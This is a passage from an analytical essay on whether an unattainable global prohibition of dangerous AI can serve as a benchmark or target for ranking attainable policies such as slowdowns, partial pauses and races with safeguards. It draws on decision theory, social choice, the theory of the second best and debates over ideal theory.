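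| Route | Value | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Worldwide surveillance | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Economic collapse | 5 | 30% | 40% |
| Average value of "no dangerous AI" | | 41.5 | 32 |

An evaluator who has to give "no dangerous AI" a single value can only average over the routes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a whole decision theory on this idea. In his theory, the value of a description *D* is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if *D* is true:

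V(D) = Σ P(route | D) × V(D by that route).

The average falls from 41.5 to 32 as voluntary restraint becomes less likely relative to collapse, so facts about what people can do affect the value of "no dangerous AI". Both averages are below the 50 points that both evaluators gave earlier to a race with safeguards, although the best version of "no dangerous AI" is worth twice as much as that race.

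Even here, the overall probability makes no difference. If each route became ten times less likely, the routes' likelihoods relative to one another would not change, so the percentages in the table and the averages would stay the same.

The natural reply is to include in the description of each future how it comes about. "No dangerous AI" then splits into three outcomes worth 100, 40 and 5, and no forecast changes those values. An evaluator can be sure that collapse is the most likely of the three and still rank voluntary restraint first. This preserves the central claim of the separation principle, that a future doesn't become worse by becoming less likely.

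But the reply implies that nobody can rank a world without dangerous AI before learning how it would come about and what would keep it in place. An evaluator needs to know how cheap the technology will become, how easily developers could hide it, and what inspectors would have to look at. Judging whether a prohibition is feasible requires largely the same facts. Value and feasibility remain separate questions, but people have to investigate them together. So a philosopher can't draw up the ranking alone and then ask engineers and diplomats which items are possible.

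It also matters how much the description of an outcome includes. If every difference between two situations creates a different outcome, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can violate the economists' consistency condition, however strangely they behave. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting a difference only if it could justify preferring one option to the other. By that standard, surveillance belongs in the description because it affects how people live, but the odds that forecasters once gave to a prohibition generally don't. People sometimes value an achievement more because it was difficult, as mountaineers do, but they are then valuing what the climbers did, not the odds someone gave them.

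### Disagreeing about the top place

A published ranking shows both the use of the principle and the trouble with short descriptions. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a 2025 forum post, uses yes-or-no questions to divide the long-run possibilities into twelve classes, then ranks them by its author's personal preference. The ranking concerns the world a century or two from now and is based mainly on the average person's quality of life. First is a world in which a few firms run superintelligent AI (convincingly better than every human at every cognitive task), society controls the AI's values, and animals and perhaps AI systems themselves are also respected. Second is a world in which control of superintelligence is spread widely. Third is "No ASI", in which nobody builds artificial superintelligence.

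AI that sets out to make people suffer ranks last. This could happen if developers accidentally reversed a sign in the AI's training. The author considered it extremely unlikely but didn't let that affect its rank.

A campaigner might rank "No ASI" first while agreeing with all of the author's forecasts. The author expects general flourishing under well-controlled superintelligence. The campaigner could expect the same and still think it better for humans to run their own affairs, even if they run them less well. More evidence about whether superintelligence can be controlled wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both are judging a future in which it is controlled.

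Other disagreements about this ranking could be less about value than they appear. The "No ASI" class includes both worlds that choose not to build superintelligence and worlds that can't. It also doesn't separate worlds that abstain by consent from those where surveillance enforces abstention. Two readers who place the class differently may therefore be picturing different worlds. The author did give a separate class, in ninth place, to a catastrophe that sets technology back for at least a century. A world after such a catastrophe might also lack superintelligence, but it ranks six places below "No ASI" because of how it got there.

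Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* centres on surveillance. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed out that temporary measures can become permanent. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants.

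Barnett worried most about how governments could keep such a pause going. He noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on hardware made computing eleven times as expensive, about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would bring the price back down. Better algorithms, which small teams anywhere can discover, would further lower the cost of building advanced AI. Any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

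Barnett observed that this can be read as an argument either that an indefinite pause is infeasible or that it would have terrible consequences, and he thought either reading should lower people's opinion of *advocating* one. That is right about advocacy, but the two readings affect the ranking differently. A lasting pause is infeasible if governments would never build the police state, but that doesn't make it less valuable. If they would build it, the pause is feasible and much worse than it sounded. Someone who calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable therefore needs two arguments, and the evidence for one may weaken the other. Barnett kept the ranking separate from the forecast. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, but opposed pushing for the police state because he didn't think the case for expecting a catastrophe was strong enough.

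Even if governments could maintain a pause without a police state, people could still disagree about whether a pause is desirable. Barnett cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that a delay of more than ten million years might be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objected that this reasoning treats people now alive as replaceable and counts only the total value of the future.

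Evaluators who accept the same forecasts and believe that a pause is feasible can still disagree about its value, depending on whose lives they care about. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that without a pause there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone soon, and that otherwise it adds 20 years to the 40 that the average living person has left. A fifty-year pause halves the chance of extinction but delays AI's benefits too long to help anyone now alive. People living today can then expect 0.9 × 60 = 54 more years without the pause and 40 with it, so an evaluator who cares mainly about them will oppose it. Suppose also that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The pause then adds 5% of ten trillion, or 500 billion, lives on average, so an evaluator who counts every life equally will consider it an enormous gain.

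## Whether an unattainable outcome helps to rank attainable ones

A person who ranks a global prohibition first still has to decide whether a race with safeguards is better than a partial pause. If the prohibition works as a benchmark, it should help her decide. She could measure how far each option falls short of it, or she could study it to find out what she values and then apply those values directly to the options. The first method is much harder to defend than the second.

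### The tallest mountain

Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, objected to what he called the transcendental approach to justice, which starts by asking what a perfectly just society would be like. He preferred to ask how to make existing societies more just. He argued that knowing the best option is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two lesser ones.

Ranking attainable outcomes doesn't require an unattainable one, because people can compare two things without knowing of a third that beats both. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, and nobody has to identify the perfect picture before judging a Picasso against a Dali. Sen's political example compared the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with a United States that had solved this problem but kept all its others.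 The second is plainly better, though neither is perfectly just.

Sen gave three reasons why a description of the ideal isn't enough to rank societies by their distance from it. Societies can fall short in different areas, such as liberty or the distribution of income. Within one area they can fall short in different ways, since there are many liberties and many ways to violate each. And people can weigh these failings differently. The same difficulties arise with AI. A partial pause resembles a prohibition because some developers have stopped, while a race with safeguards resembles it because inspectors catch some dangerous systems. Someone could know everything about the prohibition and still not know which resemblance matters more.

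Sen also denied that comparing options must eventually lead to an ideal. Comparisons are sure to identify a best option only if people can compare every pair in a finite set and do so consistently. He expected some pairs to remain unranked, because people lack information or can't settle how to weigh one consideration against another. For example, an evaluator may be certain that a coordinated slowdown is better than an unchecked race but have no view on whether a prohibition is better than the slowdown.

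Some comparisons require knowledge of the best. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and non-ideal theory*, gives the example of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest. The judges rank contestants by how closely they resemble Chaplin, so a judge who had never seen him couldn't rank them. Surveyors, however, can compare two mountains without knowing about Everest, because they measure height from sea level. Most reasons for preferring one AI future to another seem closer to the mountain case. If a slowdown is better than an unchecked race because fewer people are likely to die, an evaluator can see this without considering a prohibition.

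### What people learn from imagining the best

Sen's examples are easy ones. Valentini points out in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?* that people can see that arbitrary arrest makes a society less just without an ideal, or any theory at all. They need a theory when their intuitions are shaky or conflict. For example, they may be unsure whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is worse than one that leaves some destitute, or whether a society with the death penalty is less just than one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime. Valentini thinks that working out a general account of justice forces people to decide what matters most.

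Rawls's theory shows how an unattainable outcome could help to rank attainable ones. He put basic liberties ahead of equality of opportunity, and both ahead of the *difference principle*, which allows economic inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off. Anyone who accepts this order can rank a society that respects the basic liberties above one that violates them, however unequal incomes are in the first. Valentini concedes that the order doesn't settle how to trade off one basic liberty against another.

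But in this example the ranking comes from the order of priorities, which a person could accept without ever picturing a society that satisfies all of Rawls's principles. On Valentini's account, the picture of a just society emerges gradually as people make their judgements coherent, so it is as much a result of their comparisons as a guide to them. She also argues that justice may have an upper limit, and that people would want to know when they had reached it so that they could stop reforming. That is a good reason to study an attainable ideal, but it does not apply to an ideal that nobody can reach.

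Other defenders of ideal theory made similar arguments. Gilabert (2012), in *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory*, rejected Sen's contrast and encouraged philosophers to keep developing ambitious theories, as long as they consider feasibility carefully when putting them into practice. Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, agreed with Sen that theorists should focus less on perfect justice, but held that reformers need both kinds of theory. Adam Swift, who also defended ideal theory against Sen, saw the philosopher's job as clarifying the values at stake and judging how much each one matters.

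Swift's two jobs suggest the best case for the benchmark role, which is that thinking about an ideal can help people discover their criteria. Suppose an evaluator has always judged AI policies by how likely they are to prevent human extinction. Her ideal world is one in which nobody builds dangerous AI because citizens voted for that rule and can repeal it. She then imagines an equally safe world in which a single company imposes the rule, and likes it much less. So she cares about who decides as well as about survival, and she can now use this criterion to compare a slowdown that elected governments agree on with one that a few firms arrange in private. Imagining the ideal helped because it let her set aside the risk of extinction, which usually takes up all her attention.

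Barrett accepts that ideals can help people refine their criteria, but doubts that they help more than dystopias, history or science fiction. He also notes that many different criteria can fit the same ideal. For example, someone who thinks institutions should never take account of race and someone who thinks they should remove racial disadvantage can both call a society ideal if race has no effect on how people's lives go there. But the two will disagree about affirmative action in a society where racial prejudice is common. An evaluator who tests her criteria only against the best world could therefore settle on the wrong ones.

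### Criteria, constraints and principles

*Against Ideal Guidance* contains a more exact attack on the benchmark role. Wiens divides a political theory into three parts:

- *Evaluative criteria* spell out basic values, such as freedom, equality and security. People use them to rank possible worlds.
- *Empirical constraints* are assumptions about how the world works. They limit which worlds the theorist considers.
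- *Directive principles* separate what is permitted from what is prohibited or obligatory.

The criteria and the constraints together determine the principles. If W(C) is the set of worlds that satisfy the constraints C, the best of them are

B(C) = {w in W(C) : w is at least as good as every other world in W(C)}.

A kind of conduct or institution is permitted if it occurs in at least one of these best worlds, obligatory if it occurs in all of them, and prohibited if it occurs in none.

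On Wiens's reading, Rawls's criteria are freedom and equality. His constraints include moderate scarcity, a general willingness to comply and no dealings with other societies. His principles concern liberty, opportunity and the worst-off. Wiens uses "ideal" for the principles that hold in a fully just world, whereas in the AI example it has meant the best world itself.

If all developers will comply with any rule that governments adopt, the best world by the first evaluator's scores in the original example is the prohibition, worth 100. Careful developers stop work in that world, so stopping is obligatory. If the reckless developers will accept safeguards but refuse to stop or slow down, the prohibition and the slowdown are no longer available, and the best remaining world is the race with safeguards, worth 50. Careful developers keep working in that world, so the principle that they must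 stop no longer holds, even though the evaluator's values have not changed.

Wiens calls ideal principles "point solutions", because they apply those values to one particular set of facts. He concludes that they are uninformative about any other set. If R stands for the theorist's assumptions and F for the constraints that people really face, the argument runs as follows:

1. People may rely on the principles derived from R only if they have reason to expect that the best principles under F are the same or similar.
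2. Suppose R and F allow the same worlds. The principles are then correct, but people can know this only by investigating F. Once they have found the best worlds under F, they can derive the principles from those worlds.
3. Suppose R and F allow different worlds. The best principles under F might resemble the ideal ones or differ completely. To find out, people must first work out the best principles under F.
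4. In both cases, people have their answer before the ideal can contribute anything to it.

Wiens used this argument against ideals as destinations. Against ideals as benchmarks, he offered an example in which an economic elite threatens to move its money abroad. One society gives in, and the other strictly limits inequality. Setting the poorest group's share in the first society at 100, the shares are:

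| Society | Worst-off | Best-off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the elite | 100 | 13,000 | 130 to 1 |
| Limits inequality | 90 | 4,500 | 50 to 1 |

People in both societies have the same basic liberties and opportunities. The difference principle ranks the first society higher because its worst-off members have more. Wiens thought that freedom and equality, the values behind the principle, favour the second because the first publicly gives in to threats. A defender of Rawls could answer that ten extra units matter more to the poor than standing up to the rich. But that answer also appeals to those values, and citing the difference principle alone would not settle which society is better.

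Jubb (2016), in *Norms, Evaluations, and Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, thought Wiens had overstated his case. The reasons behind a principle often still apply when the facts change. A country that opens its borders must still not torture people, even if philosophers derived the ban on torture by imagining a closed society. So people who know why a principle holds in some circumstances can often tell whether it holds in others, without first finding the best of all feasible worlds. This is a good objection to the third step, but it works only because people know the reasons behind the principle, and for anyone ranking outcomes those reasons are what Wiens calls evaluative criteria. In the AI example, careful developers should stop under a universal ban because continuing would add to the danger. An evaluator who knows this can see that the rule may not hold if only reckless rivals would continue.

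Jubb also questions whether the model fits every theory. A *norm* requires something of someone, while an evaluation ranks things as better or worse. Wiens derives norms from evaluations, but Jubb reads Rawls as starting from a norm, that citizens must treat one another as free and equal, instead of from a ranking of societies by how much freedom and equality they contain. If Jubb is right, an ideal may help people understand what they owe one another. This doesn't support using an ideal as a benchmark, which is about ranking. Jubb concludes that ideal theory will seem pointless to anyone who puts evaluations first.

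He adds that ranking the available options may be no easier than learning from an ideal. Ranking requires forecasts of many effects and a view about how much less hunger, for example, would make up for a setback to some other goal. Applying a norm against intentional killing requires much less information. So a government that sets aside the prohibition and compares only a slowdown and a race with safeguards may still find the comparison very hard.

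Wiens's argument leaves ideals with some uses. He accepted that they may inspire people to pursue feasible reforms. His model also leaves the evaluative criteria unchanged. He claimed only that the criteria come first in *justifying* principles, so people can think about ideals before they discover their criteria. Someone convinced that no acceptable set of principles permits slavery has learned something about how she ranks worlds, although she started from a principle. The evaluator who discovered that she cares about who decides similarly learned about her criteria by thinking about an ideal world. Once she has the criterion, she can apply it without the ideal. In *From the best to the rest*, Wiens (2025) still rejects models of idealistic societies as guides to what people should do, but argues that they can sharpen explanations of how politics works.

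### Arrow's dead candidate

Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which studies ways of combining many people's rankings into one, sets a condition that bears on the benchmark role. This condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires a group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. (The consistency condition discussed earlier concerned one person's choices from different menus.) Arrow imagined a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings, and argued that the group should cross out that name and use the voters' rankings of the rest. Under Arrow's condition, an infeasible policy, like the dead candidate, can't affect how the group ranks the feasible ones.

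Some familiar voting methods violate the condition. Suppose three governments each rank four outcomes and give 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. The numbers follow an example of Arrow's.

| Outcome | Governments A and B (each) | Government C | Total | Total without the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
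| Global prohibition | 3 | 1 | 7 | – |
| Race with safeguards | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Unchecked race | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

With the prohibition on the ballot, the slowdown beats the race with safeguards by 10 points to 8. If the governments remove the prohibition because nobody can achieve it, and give 3, 2 and 1 points to the remaining outcomes, the two tie at 7, even though no government has changed its mind about which is better. Governments A and B therefore have an incentive to keep the prohibition on the ballot even if they don't believe in it, and that is a good reason to distrust the method.

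Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can satisfy his independence condition and always produce a consistent ranking if it must also accept any rankings people submit, respect unanimous preferences and avoid copying one person's ranking. He let the method use only the order in which people rank the options. A looser version of independence allows it to use scores too, as long as the ranking of two options depends only on the scores of those two. Adding up comparable scores meets this looser version and always gives a consistent ranking. Evaluators who have such scores can therefore avoid Arrow's result without letting infeasible options affect how feasible ones are ranked.

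Independence restricts how people combine rankings or scores but not how they form them, so it is compatible with learning from an ideal. If thinking about a prohibition leads a government to care more about who controls AI, the government may rerank the slowdown and the race, and the method should then use the new ranking.

### Distance from the ideal

Other methods deliberately use an ideal that nobody can reach. *Compromise programming*, which Milan Zeleny and Po-Lung Yu developed in the 1970s, helps planners choose between options judged on several criteria. Planners find the best score that any feasible option achieves on each criterion, combine those scores into an *ideal point*, and choose the option closest to it. Usually no option reaches the ideal point, because the option that scores best on one criterion scores badly on another.

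In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution to bargaining problems that uses a similar point. For each of two parties, they find the most it could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal would. These two maximum gains define the ideal point. They then choose the best deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains. Suppose two governments can divide 100 points however they like and get nothing without a deal. Each could gain at most 100, so the ideal point is (100, 100) and the solution is (50, 50).

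Now suppose a law prevents the second government from receiving more than 50. The ideal point falls to (100, 50), and the solution moves to about (67, 33), where each side gets two-thirds of its maximum. The solution changed even though the law removed only deals that the parties had not chosen. John Nash's earlier solution, which maximises the product of the two gains and satisfies a form of independence, stays at (50, 50). Kalai and Smorodinsky's answer has some appeal as a view of fairness, because an equal split would now give the second government its maximum and the first only half of its own.

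In both methods, the ideal point combines the best achievable result on each criterion, taken separately. It depends entirely on the feasible options, so adding a global prohibition that nobody can achieve would not change it. An evaluator who wants the prohibition to affect the ranking has to measure each option's distance from the prohibition.

In an example of what can go wrong, three policies have scores out of 100 for safety and benefit. One evaluator's ideal is perfectly safe AI that delivers every possible benefit, at (100, 100). Another doesn't believe such AI is possible, and her ideal is a prohibition, at (100, 30), which is perfectly safe but gives people only the benefits of less capable AI. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps in score, so policy Y is √(40² + 45²) = 60.2 from the first ideal.

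| Policy | Safety | Benefit | Distance from (100, 100) | Distance from (100, 30) | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 | 80.6 | **14.1** | 110 |
| Y | 60 | 55 | **60.2** | 47.2 | **115** |
| Z | 30 | 80 | 72.8 | 86.0 | 110 |

The evaluators agree on every score for the three policies, but the first chooses Y and the second chooses X. If they simply added safety and benefit, both would choose Y. The choice of ideal doesn't affect a ranking by sums, because every policy's total is compared with the same ideal total. The policies fall short of the first ideal by 90, 85 and 90 points, and of the second by 20, 15 and 20, so Y has the smallest shortfall in both cases.

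The second evaluator might prefer X because she cares more about safety. If so, she can state that preference as a weight. Any weight on safety above about 54%, with the rest on benefit, ranks X first without reference to the prohibition. But she could rank the prohibition first even if she weighted safety and benefit equally, because she thinks fully safe and fully beneficial AI is impossible, and the prohibition's total of 130 is higher than the other totals. With equal weights she should choose Y, but the distance measure would wrongly favor X.

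Measuring distance from an ideal also weights the criteria in ways that nobody has defended. The measure squares the gaps, so a small improvement counts for more on the criterion with the larger gap. Policy X is 10 points short of the first ideal on safety and 80 short on benefit, so an extra point of benefit reduces the distance roughly eight times as much as an extra point of safety. It is 10 points short of the second ideal on both, so the two improvements count equally. The ranking also depends on the units. If the first evaluator doubled the benefit scale, Z would be closest to her ideal, at 80.6 against 98.5 for Y and 160.3 for X. Doubling the scale would change the sum of the scores too, but an evaluator who adds scores has to choose the weights openly.

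The distance measure even penalises a policy for offering more benefit than the ideal. Suppose X is improved to score 45 on benefit with no loss of safety. Its distance from the prohibition rises from 14.1 to 18.0, because it now exceeds the prohibition's 30 points of benefit. The evaluator could count only shortfalls, which would rank the improved policy above the original. But Y would still get no credit for offering 25 more points of benefit than the prohibition. The evaluator accepted a benefit of 30 in exchange for complete safety, and she has no reason to treat it as the right amount.

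Distance from an ideal would be a suitable measure if something were best at a middle level, as room temperature is. Barrett has never come across a plausible principle of justice that works this way. In other cases, he finds the ideal redundant. For example, to measure societies by how far their level of oppression is from zero, people must first decide what counts as more or less oppression. Once they have decided, they can compare two societies directly.

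### Options that people can't have

Unavailable options can affect what people choose. Psychologists use the term *phantom alternative* for an option that looks real but that nobody can choose. In hiring experiments that Scott Highhouse published in 1996, people chose between two job candidates with different strengths. Some also saw a third candidate, similar to one of the two but better, who was no longer available. Seeing this phantom made people more likely to choose the candidate who resembled it.

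A prohibition could affect the choice among the three policies in the same way. At (100, 30), it is safer and more beneficial than X, but less beneficial than Y or Z. People who have just considered the prohibition might therefore lean towards X, which the distance measure also favours.

This shift is unreasonable if they have learned nothing new, because X, Y and Z all offer exactly what they did before. Some people would probably want to correct their choice once someone explained the effect to them.

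An unavailable option can still provide information. If several well-run companies have already hired people with the same skill, an employer has some reason to think that skill is valuable. Similarly, a government studying an unattainable prohibition might realize that it had underestimated how hard an AI catastrophe would be to undo, and could then reasonably give more weight to safety.

An evaluator can check whether thinking about the prohibition gave her a reason to change her ranking by stating what she learned without referring to the prohibition. If she concludes that safety deserves 60% of the weight, X scores 62, Y 58 and Z 50, so she has a reason to choose X that doesn't depend on the prohibition. If she can't find such a reason, she should return to the ranking she had before she thought about the prohibition.

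## Whether steps toward an unattainable outcome are improvements

An evaluator who leaves the prohibition out when ranking her options may still want to treat it as a target. This makes sense only if steps toward it are improvements, or if they lead to improvements large enough to outweigh the losses on the way.

### Going down to go up

Sen argued that people can compare two lesser mountains without referring to Everest. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that reformers are trying to reach a goal as well as compare options. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, calls this perhaps the most acclaimed answer to Sen and explains it with mountains. Climbers who only walk uphill may get stuck on a minor summit. To reach a higher one across the valley, they have to descend first, so they need to know which summit is highest and which paths lead there.

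By this argument, a reform can be right even though it makes society less just for a while. But the only reason to accept that loss is the greater justice the reform is meant to lead to. If nobody can ever reach the most just society, accepting a loss for its sake gains nothing, unless the same reform also leads to some other society more just than the original one.

### Two flaws that cancel out

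When people can't meet every condition of an ideal, meeting as many as they can may be a mistake, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra state this result, the *theorem of the second best*, roughly as follows. The value of an outcome is a function f(x, z) of two quantities, and it is greatest when x = x\* and z = z\*. If something prevents z from reaching z\*, the best choice of x may no longer be x\*, and the best available z may not be the one closest to z\*.

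A polluting monopoly shows how this happens. Suppose that a factory is the only seller of some product, and that it can sell Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs the factory 20 to make and does 40 of damage to its neighbours. Buyers value Q units at 100Q − Q²/2 in total, so after subtracting both costs, welfare is

W(Q) = 40Q − Q²/2.

The factory ignores the damage, which gives it an incentive to produce too much, but it also limits output to keep the price up. These two flaws cancel out exactly, so its profit, (80 − Q)Q, is greatest at 40 units, which is also the output that maximises welfare, at 800.

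In the textbook ideal, many firms compete and each pays a tax equal to the damage it does. Suppose the government can't pass the tax, so it only breaks up the monopoly. Competition pushes the price down to 20 and output up to 80. Buyers now gain 3,200 from their purchases, but the neighbours suffer 3,200 of damage, so welfare falls to zero.

| | No pollution tax | Tax of 40 per unit |
|---|---|---|
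| Monopoly | 40 units, welfare 800 | 20 units, welfare 600 |
| Competition | 80 units, welfare 0 | 40 units, welfare 800 |

With these numbers, either reform alone lowers welfare, though each removes one of the market's two departures from the ideal. If each unit did less than 20 of damage, breaking up an untaxed monopoly would raise welfare.

Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that meeting more of the conditions *need not* help. Hammerton and Patra complain that philosophers often wrongly take the theorem to mean that the second-best outcome can never resemble the best. They also point out an exception. If f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z), the two quantities contribute separately, so x\* is still the best choice of x whatever happens to z.

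### A pause that only some developers join

A partial pause can go wrong in a similar way, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case because it concerns quantities that vary smoothly. A prohibition requires both careful and reckless developers to stop, and it may do harm if only the careful ones do. The first evaluator's scores fit this pattern, with a partial pause (30) below a race with safeguards (50).

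Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described this problem in a 2023 post, *We're Not Ready*. He disclosed that he was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and had a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would immediately halt all work on making AI more capable in general, on building more of the chips most useful for large training runs, and on algorithms that could contribute much to general capabilities. They would lift the pause when it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then reimpose it before the risk rose again. He thought this could plausibly last for decades.

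But he feared that campaigning for this pause would produce a partial one, and he was much less sure whether that would be good. He listed several ways it could go wrong:

- Some countries pause and others don't, so many researchers move abroad and carry on.
- Governments temporarily ban large training runs but not better chips, better algorithms or improvements to finished models. When the ban ends, or someone finds a way around it, progress is much faster than it would otherwise have been, and the international race is more intense.
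- The rules have so many loopholes that they work as an honour system. People who worry about the risks leave AI development, and people who worry less race ahead.
- The same thing happens with no rules at all, or with rules aimed at the wrong target, such as the release of models instead of their training.

The second item is easy to underestimate because a ban of this kind might appear to work for years. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as the trend Barnett cited suggests, the same budget will buy four times as much computing after a five-year ban.

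Whether a partial pause reduces risk depends partly on how it affects the developers who continue. Suppose three careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and one reckless developer has a 10% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.9, or about 15%. If the careful three stop and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 10%. But if their staff and customers move to the reckless developer and double its risk to 20%, the partial pause is worse than no pause. The risk could also fall below 10% if the reckless developer mostly copies the others, because it would have less to copy once they stopped.

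Karnofsky judged two versions of a partial pause. In the first, the US Congress, with broad public support, forbids training runs larger than those behind the best existing models until scientists have a convincing way to bound the risks. He thought, with very low confidence, that this would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first and the law did nothing about chips, algorithms or other countries. In the second, a president pauses scaling through executive orders that the other party is likely to overturn. Enforcement is patchy, and the orders do nothing about chips or algorithms. He guessed that this would be bad.

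The two versions have many of the same gaps, so neither is much closer to the global pause than the other. The main difference is that he hoped a popular law would show other countries how serious the threat was and lead to better enforcement and international progress. He had no such hope for orders that the next president would probably cancel.

Karnofsky preferred a compromise in which companies promise to pause under stated conditions, such as when their safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model. Anthropic had such a policy but replaced it with a looser one in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, had advocated the change and now considered the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. He noted in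 a 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause applies Karnofsky's worry about partial pauses to a single company. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second argument, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The promise to pause therefore made honest measurement harder, although both are parts of a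 good policy.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in carrying on, so its reasoning deserves extra scrutiny. The first argument depends on how rivals would respond. If they are chasing or copying the company that stops, its pause might slow them down.

### Rugged ground

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus models the choice between improving things now and moving toward an ideal. He pictures a landscape in which height represents how just a society is, and horizontal distance represents how much its institutions differ from those of other societies. How often people face this choice depends on how rugged the landscape is, meaning how irregularly justice rises and falls as institutions change.

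In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) explained ruggedness using Stuart Kauffman's model of genes. An organism has N genes, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K of the others. If K is zero, each gene contributes independently and the landscape has one peak, like Mount Fuji. If K is N − 1, each gene's contribution depends on all the others, and changing a single gene can raise or lower fitness by any amount. Gaus replaced genes with institutions and fitness with justice.

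On Mount Fuji, people can reach the top by always going uphill, as Sen supposed, without knowing where it is. On the most rugged ground, people can't infer how just a society is from how just its neighbours are, so only a perfect map would help. An ideal is therefore necessary as a guide only on moderately rugged ground, where people can tell which nearby steps lead up, but always going up may lead them away from the highest peak. Wiens considers this an underappreciated insight.

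The polluting monopoly is a small example of rugged ground. If each unit does 30 of damage instead of 40, and the tax is also 30, the untaxed monopoly is worth 1,200 and the ideal, with both competition and the tax, is worth 1,250. Breaking up the monopoly without the tax gives only 800, and the tax without competition gives about 938. Either reform alone therefore makes the outcome worse, although both together make it slightly better.

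In Gaus's example, a society decides about four things: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, to officials or to a vote, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible societies. Officials now decide on public goods and the market decides the rest, which some democratic socialists score at 50. In their ideal, worth 100, people vote on everything except private goods. Letting people vote on public goods would be a step toward this ideal, but as long as the market sets incomes, the rich might control the votes, and the score would fall to 40. Having officials set incomes would share them more fairly and raise the score to 60, but Gaus counts this as a step away from the ideal because it gives power to an expert elite.

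The direction of that last step is debatable. The society differs from the ideal in the same three areas before and after it, so by a simple count of differences it would be no further away. Reformers therefore need to decide which similarities matter before they can say whether they are approaching an ideal.

Gaus calls the dilemma The Choice. Suppose that the socialists can either go up to 60 and stay there, or go down to 40 with a probability p of later reaching 100. If they fail, they stay at 40. Going down has the higher expected value if

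100p + 40(1 − p) > 60,

which means that p must be more than one third. If they have overestimated the ideal and it is really worth 70, p must be more than two thirds. For an ideal that no series of steps can ever reach, p is zero, and they should never go down for its sake. If the ideal is only out of reach today, p may be higher.

Gaus doubts that people can estimate either the probability or the value, because they have to predict how institutions would work together in a society very unlike their own. He expects them to revise their view of the ideal on the way: "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, published *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray*, an essay by a former believer in a stateless society who came to share this doubt. He warns that anyone who accepts clear moral harms now for the sake of an ideal should be very certain that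 it is the right one.

The same doubt applies to a lasting prohibition of dangerous AI, which nobody has lived under. People know more about the effects of testing and security rules. This favours choosing those rules when they conflict with pursuing a prohibition, but it doesn't make a theory of the ideal useless. Gaus argued that ideal theorists must often choose the ideal over local improvements, or their theory would give little guidance. Wiens thought his case hasty, because knowing what they would have to give up to pursue each option might also persuade people to settle for the local improvement.

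### Aiming at the ideal and ending up elsewhere

In his 2014 paper on the feasibility frontier, Wiens made a more general case against using ideals as targets. He assumed that people ought to bring about the best world they can reach, and asked whether they could expect aiming at the ideal to take them there. He argued that, as with ideal principles, people can't know this until they have worked out what that best reachable world is like. The path to an unattainable ideal starts from conditions that don't exist, so aiming at the ideal works only if that path and the path from the present eventually lead to the same arrangements.

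Suppose the prohibition is out of reach and the best reachable outcome is a coordinated slowdown. Both require inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing, so training inspectors helps either way. But a prohibition requires the leading laboratories to stop their most advanced work, while a slowdown might depend on their continuing it under supervision so that researchers can study the systems. A government aiming at the prohibition would therefore be right to train inspectors but could be wrong to halt this work.

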